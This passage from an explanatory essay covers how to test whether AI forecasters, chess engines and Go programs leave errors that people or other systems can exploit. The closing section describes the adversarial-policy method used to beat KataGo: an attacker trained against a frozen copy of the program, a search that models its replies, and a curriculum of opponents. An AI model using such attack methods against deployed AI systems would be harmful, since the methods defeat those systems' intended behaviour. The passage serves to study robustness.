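In the example, $D$ is $0.25^2=0.0625$ and the AI leads by 0.0125, which again gives a weight of 0.4. The weight falls to zero only if the AI's lead equals $D$, so its lead would have to be five times as large. If an AI and a person are equally accurate but sometimes disagree, the best weight is one half. An AI that has only just caught up with the best human forecasters is therefore not efficient relative to them.

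With a finite number of questions, the fitted weight is almost never exactly zero, even if the person guesses at random. So the observer should fit the weight on one set of questions and check whether the mixture beats the AI on later ones. In the example, the weight has a standard error of about 0.09, so 0.4 is clearly above zero. If the true weight were 0.1, the observer would need about 1,300 questions to expect an estimate two standard errors above zero.

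The observer should also correct any bias found in the first step before adding the person's forecasts. Otherwise the person may get credit for removing overconfidence that anyone could have removed by looking at the AI's record.

Finally, the person should forecast before seeing the AI's answer. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with the roles reversed, adding forecasts from four language models to existing ones from markets, crowds and statistical methods. When the models saw only the questions and couldn't search the web, the best model's Brier score over 4,974 questions was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but a mixture still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%. When the models saw the existing forecasts before answering, the benefit of combining the forecasts fell by about half.

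### Cases that look alike to every model

A single weight for all cases can hide cases where a person's judgement is useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a more flexible test and applies it to emergency patients with internal bleeding. The test pairs patients whose records are nearly identical and randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within the pairs. If the decisions contain no useful information beyond the records, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones.

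Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one patient needed to stay in hospital, the other didn't, and the doctor admitted exactly one. If the records contain everything the doctor knows, the doctor should choose correctly in about 50 pairs. The chance of getting at least 65 right by luck is less than one in 500.

In the real data, a standard risk score based on nine measurements was arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions. But the test still gave strong evidence that the doctors were using information that the score didn't include.

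Two patients rarely have identical records, and they never have identical X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that look alike to every model in some class $\mathcal F$. A group $S$ qualifies if

$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X),Y\mid X\in S)\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F$$

Here $X$ is the models' input and $Y$ is the outcome. Within such a group, no model's predictions rise or fall noticeably with the outcome. Algorithms for multicalibration can find these groups. The observer then checks whether an expert's judgement $\hat Y$ still predicts outcomes within each group. If it does, the expert's judgement reflects something that no model in the class captures.

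Alur and colleagues prove that a simple regression on the expert's judgement then beats every model in the class, lowering the average squared error within the group by at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2$, apart from a small term of $2\alpha$. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor diagnoses illness in 70% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones. The covariance is 0.1, so using the doctor's judgement lowers the error by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

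They tried the method on eight leading programs for reading chest X-rays. The programs and three radiologists checked 500 X-rays for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The majority verdict of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the programs and the three radiologists performed about equally well.

But all eight programs diagnosed atelectasis in the same 148 patients, or 29.6% of the total. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. The programs' answers couldn't separate them, whereas the radiologists could to some extent:

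| Radiologist | Correctly diagnosed, of 106 with the condition | Correctly cleared, of 42 without it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89 | 18 |
| Second | 77 | 20 |
| Third | 99 | 8 |

Replacing the programs' verdicts with a radiologist's would reduce the number of errors in this group by at most one. The programs make 42 errors, the first and third radiologists make 41 each, and the second makes 51. The radiologists' verdicts are more useful as evidence for adjusting the estimated probability that a patient has the condition. About 72% of the group had it, but only 17 of the 35 patients the first radiologist cleared did. An observer should therefore lower the estimate from 72% to about 49% when this radiologist disagrees with the programs.

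The result has two weaknesses. Other radiologists supplied the correct answers, so a mistake that radiologists tend to share would count as skill. The test also used only yes-or-no answers, and a program that gave probabilities might have separated some of the 148 patients itself.

The radiologists saw only the same X-rays as the programs, so if their advantage is real, they were reading the images better. The emergency doctors had side information, because they could talk to their patients and examine them. An observer can tell these two kinds of advantage apart by giving the expert only the data the AI has. If the expert's judgement then stops predicting the AI's errors, the advantage came from side information, and the AI may need only better data. If the judgement still predicts the errors, the AI needs to make better use of the data it already has.

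This matters when a claim of efficiency assumes that both sides have the same information. In another experiment by Alur and colleagues, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room and guessed whether they had escaped. An algorithm that was given only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human guessers. Human guesses still helped predict the outcome among cases the algorithm rated alike. But people saw the whole photograph, so this doesn't show that they reasoned better than the algorithm.

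### When the outcomes are years away

Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2035, but an observer can check whether they contradict each other. If an AI gives an event a 50% chance and its negation a 60% chance, the observer knows the total is ten points too high. The AI therefore isn't efficient about this pair, although the observer can't tell which forecast is wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. It treats the forecasts as prices from an automated market maker, which changes its price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p$ earns $\ln(p/p_0)$ dollars if the event happens, and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$ dollars if it doesn't.

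In the example, the trader moves the event to some price $p$ and its negation to $1-p$, so that the prices add up to 100%. The total profit is

$$\ln\frac{p}{0.5}+\ln\frac{p}{0.4}=\ln\frac{p^2}{0.2}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \ln\frac{(1-p)^2}{0.3}\ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

The guaranteed profit is largest when the trader earns the same amount whether or not the event happens. Here that amount is about one cent, at prices of about 45% for the event and 55% for its negation. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check. The measure penalizes contradictions more heavily near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total that is ten points away from 100%, but they earn the trader almost six cents.

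The researchers applied ten kinds of check to language models from 2024. One required the probability that two events both happen to equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Even o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

They then compared the models' inconsistency with their Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. A positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate.

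| Measure | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general-knowledge test (MMLU) | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The overall arbitrage measure predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than a general-knowledge test did. Stronger models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting, which may explain part of the correlation. The study also covered few models. An AI can pass several of the checks without using any information about the events. For example, if it always answers 50%, its probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 100%.

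Forcing an AI to be consistent didn't reliably make its forecasts of real events more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions, finds the consistent prices that the trader would choose, and uses those as its forecasts. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks it used to find those prices, but not reliably on other checks.

The 50% and 60% example helps to explain this. Changing the forecasts to 45% and 55% lowers the Brier score whatever happens, but only by 0.0025 on average over the two questions. If the event happens, the change has improved the forecast for its negation but worsened the forecast for the event itself. A failed consistency check is therefore good evidence that an AI is inefficient, but it gives the observer little help in correcting any one forecast.

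### AI forecasters and the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a continually updated forecasting test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

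In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On questions about data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

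The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical model to compare them with AI forecasts of later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' company, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute gives the same caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The age of the answers is an even bigger problem for a test of efficiency, because an observer can't calculate how much two forecasters disagree, or how best to combine their forecasts, unless both forecast the same events.

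The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to a team of the ten best AI bots. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each season, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
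| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%, far too small to be statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking, ahead of every individual bot.

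Even so, mixing in the professionals' forecasts would have improved the bots' score in both 2026 seasons. Under logarithmic scoring, an equal mixture of two forecasts scores at least the average of their two scores, and more if the forecasts differ. In spring, the mixture would have beaten the bots alone by at least 0.6 points per question.

The bots would have had to outscore the professionals to be efficient relative to them. The published uncertainty for the spring season implies that scores varied by about 18 points from question to question. If the bots had been efficient, disagreements of that size should have given them an average lead of roughly $18^2/200\approx1.6$ points. They trailed by 1.25, but the 95% confidence interval for their lead, −4.87 to 2.37, includes 1.6. The best guess from the spring data is that the bots were not efficient, but 99 questions are too few to be sure.

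AI agents also do well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He thinks researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters do on other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A claim of efficiency based on the tournaments shouldn't extend to conditional questions like this one.

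### AI forecasters and prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade bets on events, and the prices serve as probabilities. An active market is a stronger test of an AI's estimates than most groups of people are. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score of the market price (lower is better). Earlier research found that such groups forecast as well as human crowds, but those crowds were made up of generalists who each forecast separately. Traders often know the subject, react to each other and keep updating the price.

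*ForecastGym* (2026) tested what language models add to a market price:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of four language models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One fifth models, four fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

The Brier score of a mixture is a quadratic function of the weight. Fitting a quadratic to these four scores puts the best weight for the models slightly below zero, so an observer who knows the market price should ignore these models. The models are far from efficient relative to anyone who can look up the price.

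The result can differ for a stronger system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one that searches for news and combines ten forecasts. On heavily traded markets, the system's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111, but a mixture of the two with a weight of 0.67 on the market did better than either, scoring 0.106. The AI and the market were therefore each inefficient relative to the other.

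On ForecastBench's market questions, the same system scored 0.075 when it saw the market price and 0.085 when it didn't, while the market scored 0.097. Adding the price to the forecasts that scored 0.075 didn't improve them, probably because the system had already seen it. Both tests used past events, though the researchers estimated that later news had leaked into fewer than 2% of the search results.

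Access to prices also complicates the claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters, because a forecaster can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough finished questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received. None, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did better than the price after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The forecasters' changes to the price may still contain information, because a change in the right direction can hurt the score if it is too large.

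### People working together with an AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis combined 106 experiments in which people could use an AI's advice as they liked. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the combination typically beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding people typically made the results worse when the AI was better.

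Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with an AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. The experiments varied widely, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

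These losses don't show that the AI systems were efficient relative to the people, because people may have useful information and still give it the wrong weight. In the example with 400 events, the best adjustment moves the AI's forecasts 40% of the way towards the person's. Moving them more than 80% of the way makes them worse than the AI's forecasts alone. An encompassing test avoids this problem by estimating the weight from past outcomes.

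Combining may also gain little because people and AI systems make similar errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of human forecasters and GPT-5 on ForecastBench questions. This figure deserves little weight because the data may be faulty. The average squared errors were 0.51 for people and 0.45 for GPT-5, while always answering 50% would give 0.25. Wrongly recorded outcomes would make both forecasters' errors look alike. When people and GPT-5 predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22. Adding GPT-5's predictions to the corrected human ones reduced the squared error by just under 3%.

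A small pilot study suggests that the results depend heavily on how people use the AI. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had people forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, some with an AI and some without:

| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
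| People who used the AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Most people who used an AI did worse than the AI alone. The nine who reasoned back and forth with it did better than the best single model, which scored 0.046. But Ming grouped people afterwards, using records of how they had worked, and the groups also differed in traits such as curiosity and intellectual humility, so the study can't show that other people would do as well by working the same way. Ming is preparing a larger study.

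## Checking whether people can find better moves than a chess engine

To judge an agent's choices, an observer needs to know the agent's goal. This is easy in chess, where a win is worth one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. An engine's move is a mistake if another move would lead to a higher expected score, regardless of how the engine chose its move.

In the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky advised on Arbital that ordinary players, though not every human expert, should trust a modern engine's odd-looking moves. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares two engines from an ordinary player's position. A fairly strong amateur might beat an engine from 1985, and might notice that it moves its queen more often than is needed to win. The same person can't detect any such habit in an engine from 2015 without a computer's help.

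Before the engine plays, a person who disagrees with it can write down a move they think is better. To test this, an observer can play many games from the position after each move, with a strong engine on both sides. If the person's move raises the expected score by 0.05 points and half the games end in draws, about 400 games from each position would put the difference two standard errors above zero. As with forecasts, the person should be scored on the total effect of all their corrections, including the bad ones.

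### How engines search, and what they miss

Chess engines look ahead through continuations and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Stockfish, generally considered the strongest engine, evaluates enormous numbers of positions with a small, fast neural network and assumes that each side will always choose its best move. It scores positions in pawns, so +3 means an advantage worth roughly three pawns. To save time, it searches unpromising continuations less deeply or skips them.

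Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network is larger and slower. For each position it estimates the result and also gives every legal move $a$ a probability $P(a)$ of being the right one. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, describe how AlphaZero uses these numbers. At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of

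$$Q(a)+C\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $C$ controls how much the search explores.

Suppose the network gives a natural-looking move a probability of 90% and the search values it at 0.5. The best move is a strange sacrifice, which the network gives only 0.1%. An untried move starts with $Q=0$, so if $C=2$, the search won't try the sacrifice until it has spent about 64,000 steps on the position.

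Stockfish can miss moves too. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed position that White can win. At first the engine rated Black 2.84 pawns ahead. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the forced checkmate takes 30 half-moves (single moves by one player), but the engine had to reach a nominal depth of 37 to find the right first move, because its shortcuts kept directing the search to other continuations.

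More search eventually solves a puzzle like this one, but it helps much less with a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break through. Suppose Black is a rook and a bishop ahead, but the pawns form a locked wall that no black piece can get past. A person can see that nothing will ever change. An engine that looks 20 or 40 half-moves ahead finds that Black still has that advantage at the end of every line, so it evaluates the position as winning for Black. The game is a draw if both players make 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 half-moves away.

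### Fortresses in puzzles and in real games

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed a well-known position of this kind. White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But all three bishops move on dark squares, and the queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, so White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

Zahavy and colleagues built a test set of 53 positions from two of Penrose's puzzles, variations on them, and other fortresses and blocked positions. An engine had to judge each one as a win, a draw or a loss. A second set contained 15 puzzles that required a series of correct moves, often as part of a very long plan.

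| Engine and time per move | Fortress and blocked positions | Long puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, 20 minutes | 32.2% | 46.7% |
| Stockfish 15, 2 minutes | 42.3% | 46.7% |
| Stockfish 15, 20 minutes | 56.6% | 51.3% |
| Crystal 4.1, 20 minutes | 58.5% | 53.3% |

Crystal is a version of Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses, but with 20 minutes a move it did only slightly better than Stockfish 15. According to Zahavy and colleagues, humans can solve most such puzzles. We can infer little about ordinary chess from these percentages, because people chose or composed the positions to trick computers. On a large set of puzzles from online games, Stockfish 15 solved more than 99%.

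The errors in the fortress set are partly predictable. A web version of Stockfish evaluated Penrose's position as winning for Black. It still did so when Black had two bishops instead of three, but rated the position correctly as a draw when Black had only one. Someone who understands the position can therefore predict that the engine's evaluation will be biased toward the side with the extra pieces.

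A small version of AlphaZero solved under 4% of the fortress set. After practising by playing against itself from these positions, without seeing the answers, it solved 96%. But it hadn't learned the general idea. It solved 15 of 17 test positions when they were similar to the ones it had practised on, but only two of 17 when they came from a different family. A person who has understood one fortress can often recognize another kind, so human advice could plausibly help in these positions.

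An error in evaluation matters for instrumental efficiency only if it leads to a worse move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which one probably did. Stockfish had a winning position against Leela, but Leela built a fortress and drew. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its advantage at seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above +3, which normally means a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves. If Stockfish had recognized the fortress early enough, it might have stopped Leela from building it.

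In another game, Leela trapped a white rook with a pawn move, and Stockfish took several more moves to detect that it was in trouble, despite searching hundreds of millions of positions. Monroe and Chalmers call Leela's understanding of such positions humanlike. But Leela found these moves, and we can't tell from the games whether a human watching would have found them too.

In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura planned a game around an error he expected from Rybka, the top engine of the time. He closed the position, then offered sacrifices until the engine pressed too hard and lost. More recently he used similar tactics to draw against an engine called Mittens. Zahavy and colleagues say that such successes have become rarer as engines have improved.

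All the fortress failures described above come from versions of Stockfish from 2024 or earlier. The Stockfish project says that version 18 detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, and version 19 has since replaced it. A claim that the current Stockfish misjudges fortresses therefore needs a new test on the old positions. The human insight into those positions may still be correct but no longer improve the engine's play. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) used AI to create crowded positions that often take Stockfish a long time to solve, but it may still find the answer.

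### Finding errors without knowing the right move

Most people can't tell whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly, but they can often tell when two of its evaluations contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to test Leela with four rules:

- Forced moves. If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation.
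- Board transformations. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation.
- Position mirroring. If White and Black swap positions and it becomes the other side's turn, the player to move should have the same chances as before.
- Recommended moves. If a player makes the move that Leela considers best, the evaluation should stay about the same, because it already assumes good play.

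For three of the rules, they used 400,000 middlegame positions from games between masters. Board transformations require positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 artificial ones in which White and Black have the same four pieces.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table gives the share of positions where two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount:

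| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

If two evaluations that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more. Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

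A beginner can recognize this as a blunder once somebody points it out, but predicting it is much harder. The difference after a recommended move was above 0.5 in about 120 of the 400,000 positions, so a beginner who expected a blunder that large from every recommendation would nearly always be wrong.

But the beginner could use the rule as a test. Before accepting a recommended move, they could enter it on the board, have Leela evaluate the new position, and look for another move if Leela's winning chances had fallen sharply. This takes no skill at chess, and it would have caught the rook move in time. But it takes extra computing, so the result should be compared with Leela searching alone for twice as long. If the longer search finds the same errors, the beginner has contributed only computing time.

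Fluri and colleagues let Leela search 400 positions per evaluation, which would take AlphaZero about a tenth of a second per move, according to Zahavy and colleagues. With eight times as much search, contradictions after recommended moves became only 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the size of the contradiction. If that trend continued, making them 100 times rarer would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

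Searching deliberately for errors found more of them than random sampling did. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that started with 1,000 random pawnless boards, kept those with the largest contradictions, swapped pieces between them and made small random changes. They ran it against a stronger Leela that searched 1,600 positions. Contradictions above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random boards, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% of boards in three runs of the algorithm. A low failure rate on ordinary positions is therefore weak evidence of how an engine will do against an opponent who can choose the positions, as attacks on Go programs have also shown.

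Stockfish 15.1 also broke all four rules. With just enough search to match Leela's strength, its evaluations before and after a recommended move contradicted each other by more than 0.5 in 1.1% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish more readily rates a win or loss as certain. An older, hand-coded method of evaluating positions gave fewer contradictions when Stockfish searched about 50 times as many positions. This advantage disappeared with equal search, so the extra search probably explains it.

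Later tests also suggest that Stockfish's consistency depends on how deeply it searches. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two of them. Méndez and colleagues found contradictions under every rule they tried on more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced these results at the original search depth of ten half-moves, but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper and when the positions came from real games. They report that for each position, the contradictions disappear beyond some depth. A claim about an engine's efficiency should therefore state how long the engine can search, as well as how long the observer has to think.

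### Does a person still add anything to an engine?

People once greatly improved engines' play. From 1998, Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were skilled at directing the engines and deciding which one to trust.

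A person can still help an engine by making it search moves it would otherwise neglect. Zahavy and colleagues describe a study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who gave Leela a collection of fortress positions. Even after a million steps of search, the best version of Leela didn't solve all of them, often because it had hardly explored the right move. Leela did better when he considered several of its top moves instead of only the first and guided it through the stages of the solution. However, Steingrimsson chose positions where he expected engines to struggle.

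Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten AlphaZero players with different styles and had each play the standard AlphaZero from 74 openings. The team's main player was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. An automatic rule that chose a player for each opening raised this advantage to 50 points, and choosing the best player for each opening in hindsight raised it to 60. A person choosing a player for each opening could therefore have added at most about ten points to the automatic rule's gain.

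Correspondence chess is the obvious place to check whether people can still improve on an engine's moves, because players have days for each move and the game's international federation allows engines. Almost every game in the top events now ends in a draw, but the players could still be improving on their engines' moves. Both sides have strong engines, and if good play from the starting position leads to a draw, a slightly better move usually won't change the result.

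A direct test would match an engine with a human adviser against the same engine alone, with equal hardware and time. Suppose 90% of the games were draws and the adviser raised the score from 50% to 51%. The experiment would need about 1,000 games for this gain to be two standard errors above zero, which would take a very long time at the pace of correspondence chess. Starting from unbalanced openings would produce fewer draws and give the adviser more chances to affect the result.

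Whatever people can add to a champion engine's play, other engines can clearly add more, and they have repeatedly found better moves than the champion's. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that a later version of Stockfish identifies one of Stockfish 8's moves against AlphaZero as a crucial mistake. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a new network that made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. With networks of this type, Leela won three tournaments ahead of Stockfish, including a cup in which it beat Stockfish in the final. According to the Stockfish project, version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18, which means scoring about 56 points in 100 games against it.

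### Strong play and perfect play

Chess is unsolved except for endings with a handful of pieces, so nobody can count all of an engine's mistakes. That is possible in simpler games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on two games for which a computer can calculate the best moves. They define superhuman play as beating people or strong practical opponents, and perfect play as choosing a best move in every legal position.

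One game was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The other was Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a rectangular board, together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

Each agent played 60 games against itself. Kong and colleagues then trained a second version that also learned from the solver's answers:

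| Game | Best moves, ordinary agent | Perfect games | Best moves, agent trained with answers | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

The Connect Four solver prefers faster wins, so some of the agent's "mistakes" may only have delayed a win. But in a game that Kong and colleagues analyse move by move, the position kept switching between won, drawn and lost. The results show how far strong play can be from perfect play, but Kong and colleagues didn't test the agents against people.

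Chomp also shows why an imperfect agent can still be efficient relative to a person. The first player has a simple way to win on a square board. They take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves in the other line. In the games that Kong and colleagues show on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the ordinary agent made a winning move whenever there was one.

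No such simple rule is known for most rectangular boards, but the first player can always win on them too. If taking only the bottom right square were a losing first move, the second player would have a winning reply. But that reply would also have removed the bottom right square if played first, so the first player could have opened with it and won.

On both rectangular boards, the ordinary agent's first move was wrong in all 60 games. Someone who knows this record can predict that its next opening move will be wrong, but without a computer they probably can't name a winning one. The agent may still be instrumentally efficient relative to them, because that requires only that they can't name a better strategy. It clearly isn't efficient relative to someone with a solver, because a 10 × 11 board has only about 350,000 possible positions and an ordinary computer can work out which of them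 are winning.

The agent that played 60 perfect games on this board still made mistakes. When Kong and colleagues gave it 35 positions reached by random moves, it chose a winning move in only 29. It had learned the positions that arise when it plays well, so an opponent who could steer the game into other positions might still beat it.

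## Searching for exploitable errors in superhuman Go programs

Go provides the clearest example of an opponent steering a strong program into positions it plays badly. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, easily beats the best human players in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though beginners could beat this opponent.

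In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. Stones stay where they are placed unless their group runs out of liberties, in which case the opponent captures the group and takes its stones off the board. A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins, so the capture of one large group often decides the game.

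### Why ordinary games are a weak test

KataGo learns by playing against itself, using a neural network and a tree search like AlphaZero's. Training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search weighted most heavily and who won the game. The improved network plays the next games.

This process removes mistakes that KataGo can punish. But both players use the same network, so if it wrongly evaluates a group as safe, the owner won't defend the group and the opponent won't attack it. The training games then contain little evidence of the mistake.

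Such a mistake also has almost no effect on results against other players. David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimated in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the positions that expose this weakness arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Suppose two programs are equally strong, except that one loses every game in which such a position arises, instead of half of them. Its score against the other falls from 50% to 49.95%. It would take about four million games for this difference to reach two standard errors.

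Go players had used KataGo as an opponent and a teacher since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. The researchers also failed to reveal it with simple programs that copied KataGo's moves in mirror image, filled in the edge of the board or played at random. None did well when KataGo used as few as four visits per move (a visit is one step of its search).

A 2019 public test of OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2, had the same limitation. The program had just beaten the world champions, and OpenAI let anyone play against it. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. The strategies people happened to try rarely worked, but this is weak evidence of how well the best possible strategy would have done.

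### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the attacker, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves, because its task was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The attacker also used a different kind of search, which took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply. Suppose a trap loses if the opponent answers correctly and wins otherwise, and KataGo's network chooses the correct answer only 5% of the time. An ordinary search would reject the trap, but the attacker's search would give it a 95% chance of winning.

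An attacker that loses every game learns very little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version. Once it could beat the strongest network, they gradually increased how much that network searched before each move.

The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely. The researchers then repeated the training against KataGo with this rule, and the new attacker found a much more serious weakness. It also worked against KataGo without the rule:

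| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human at a little over 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

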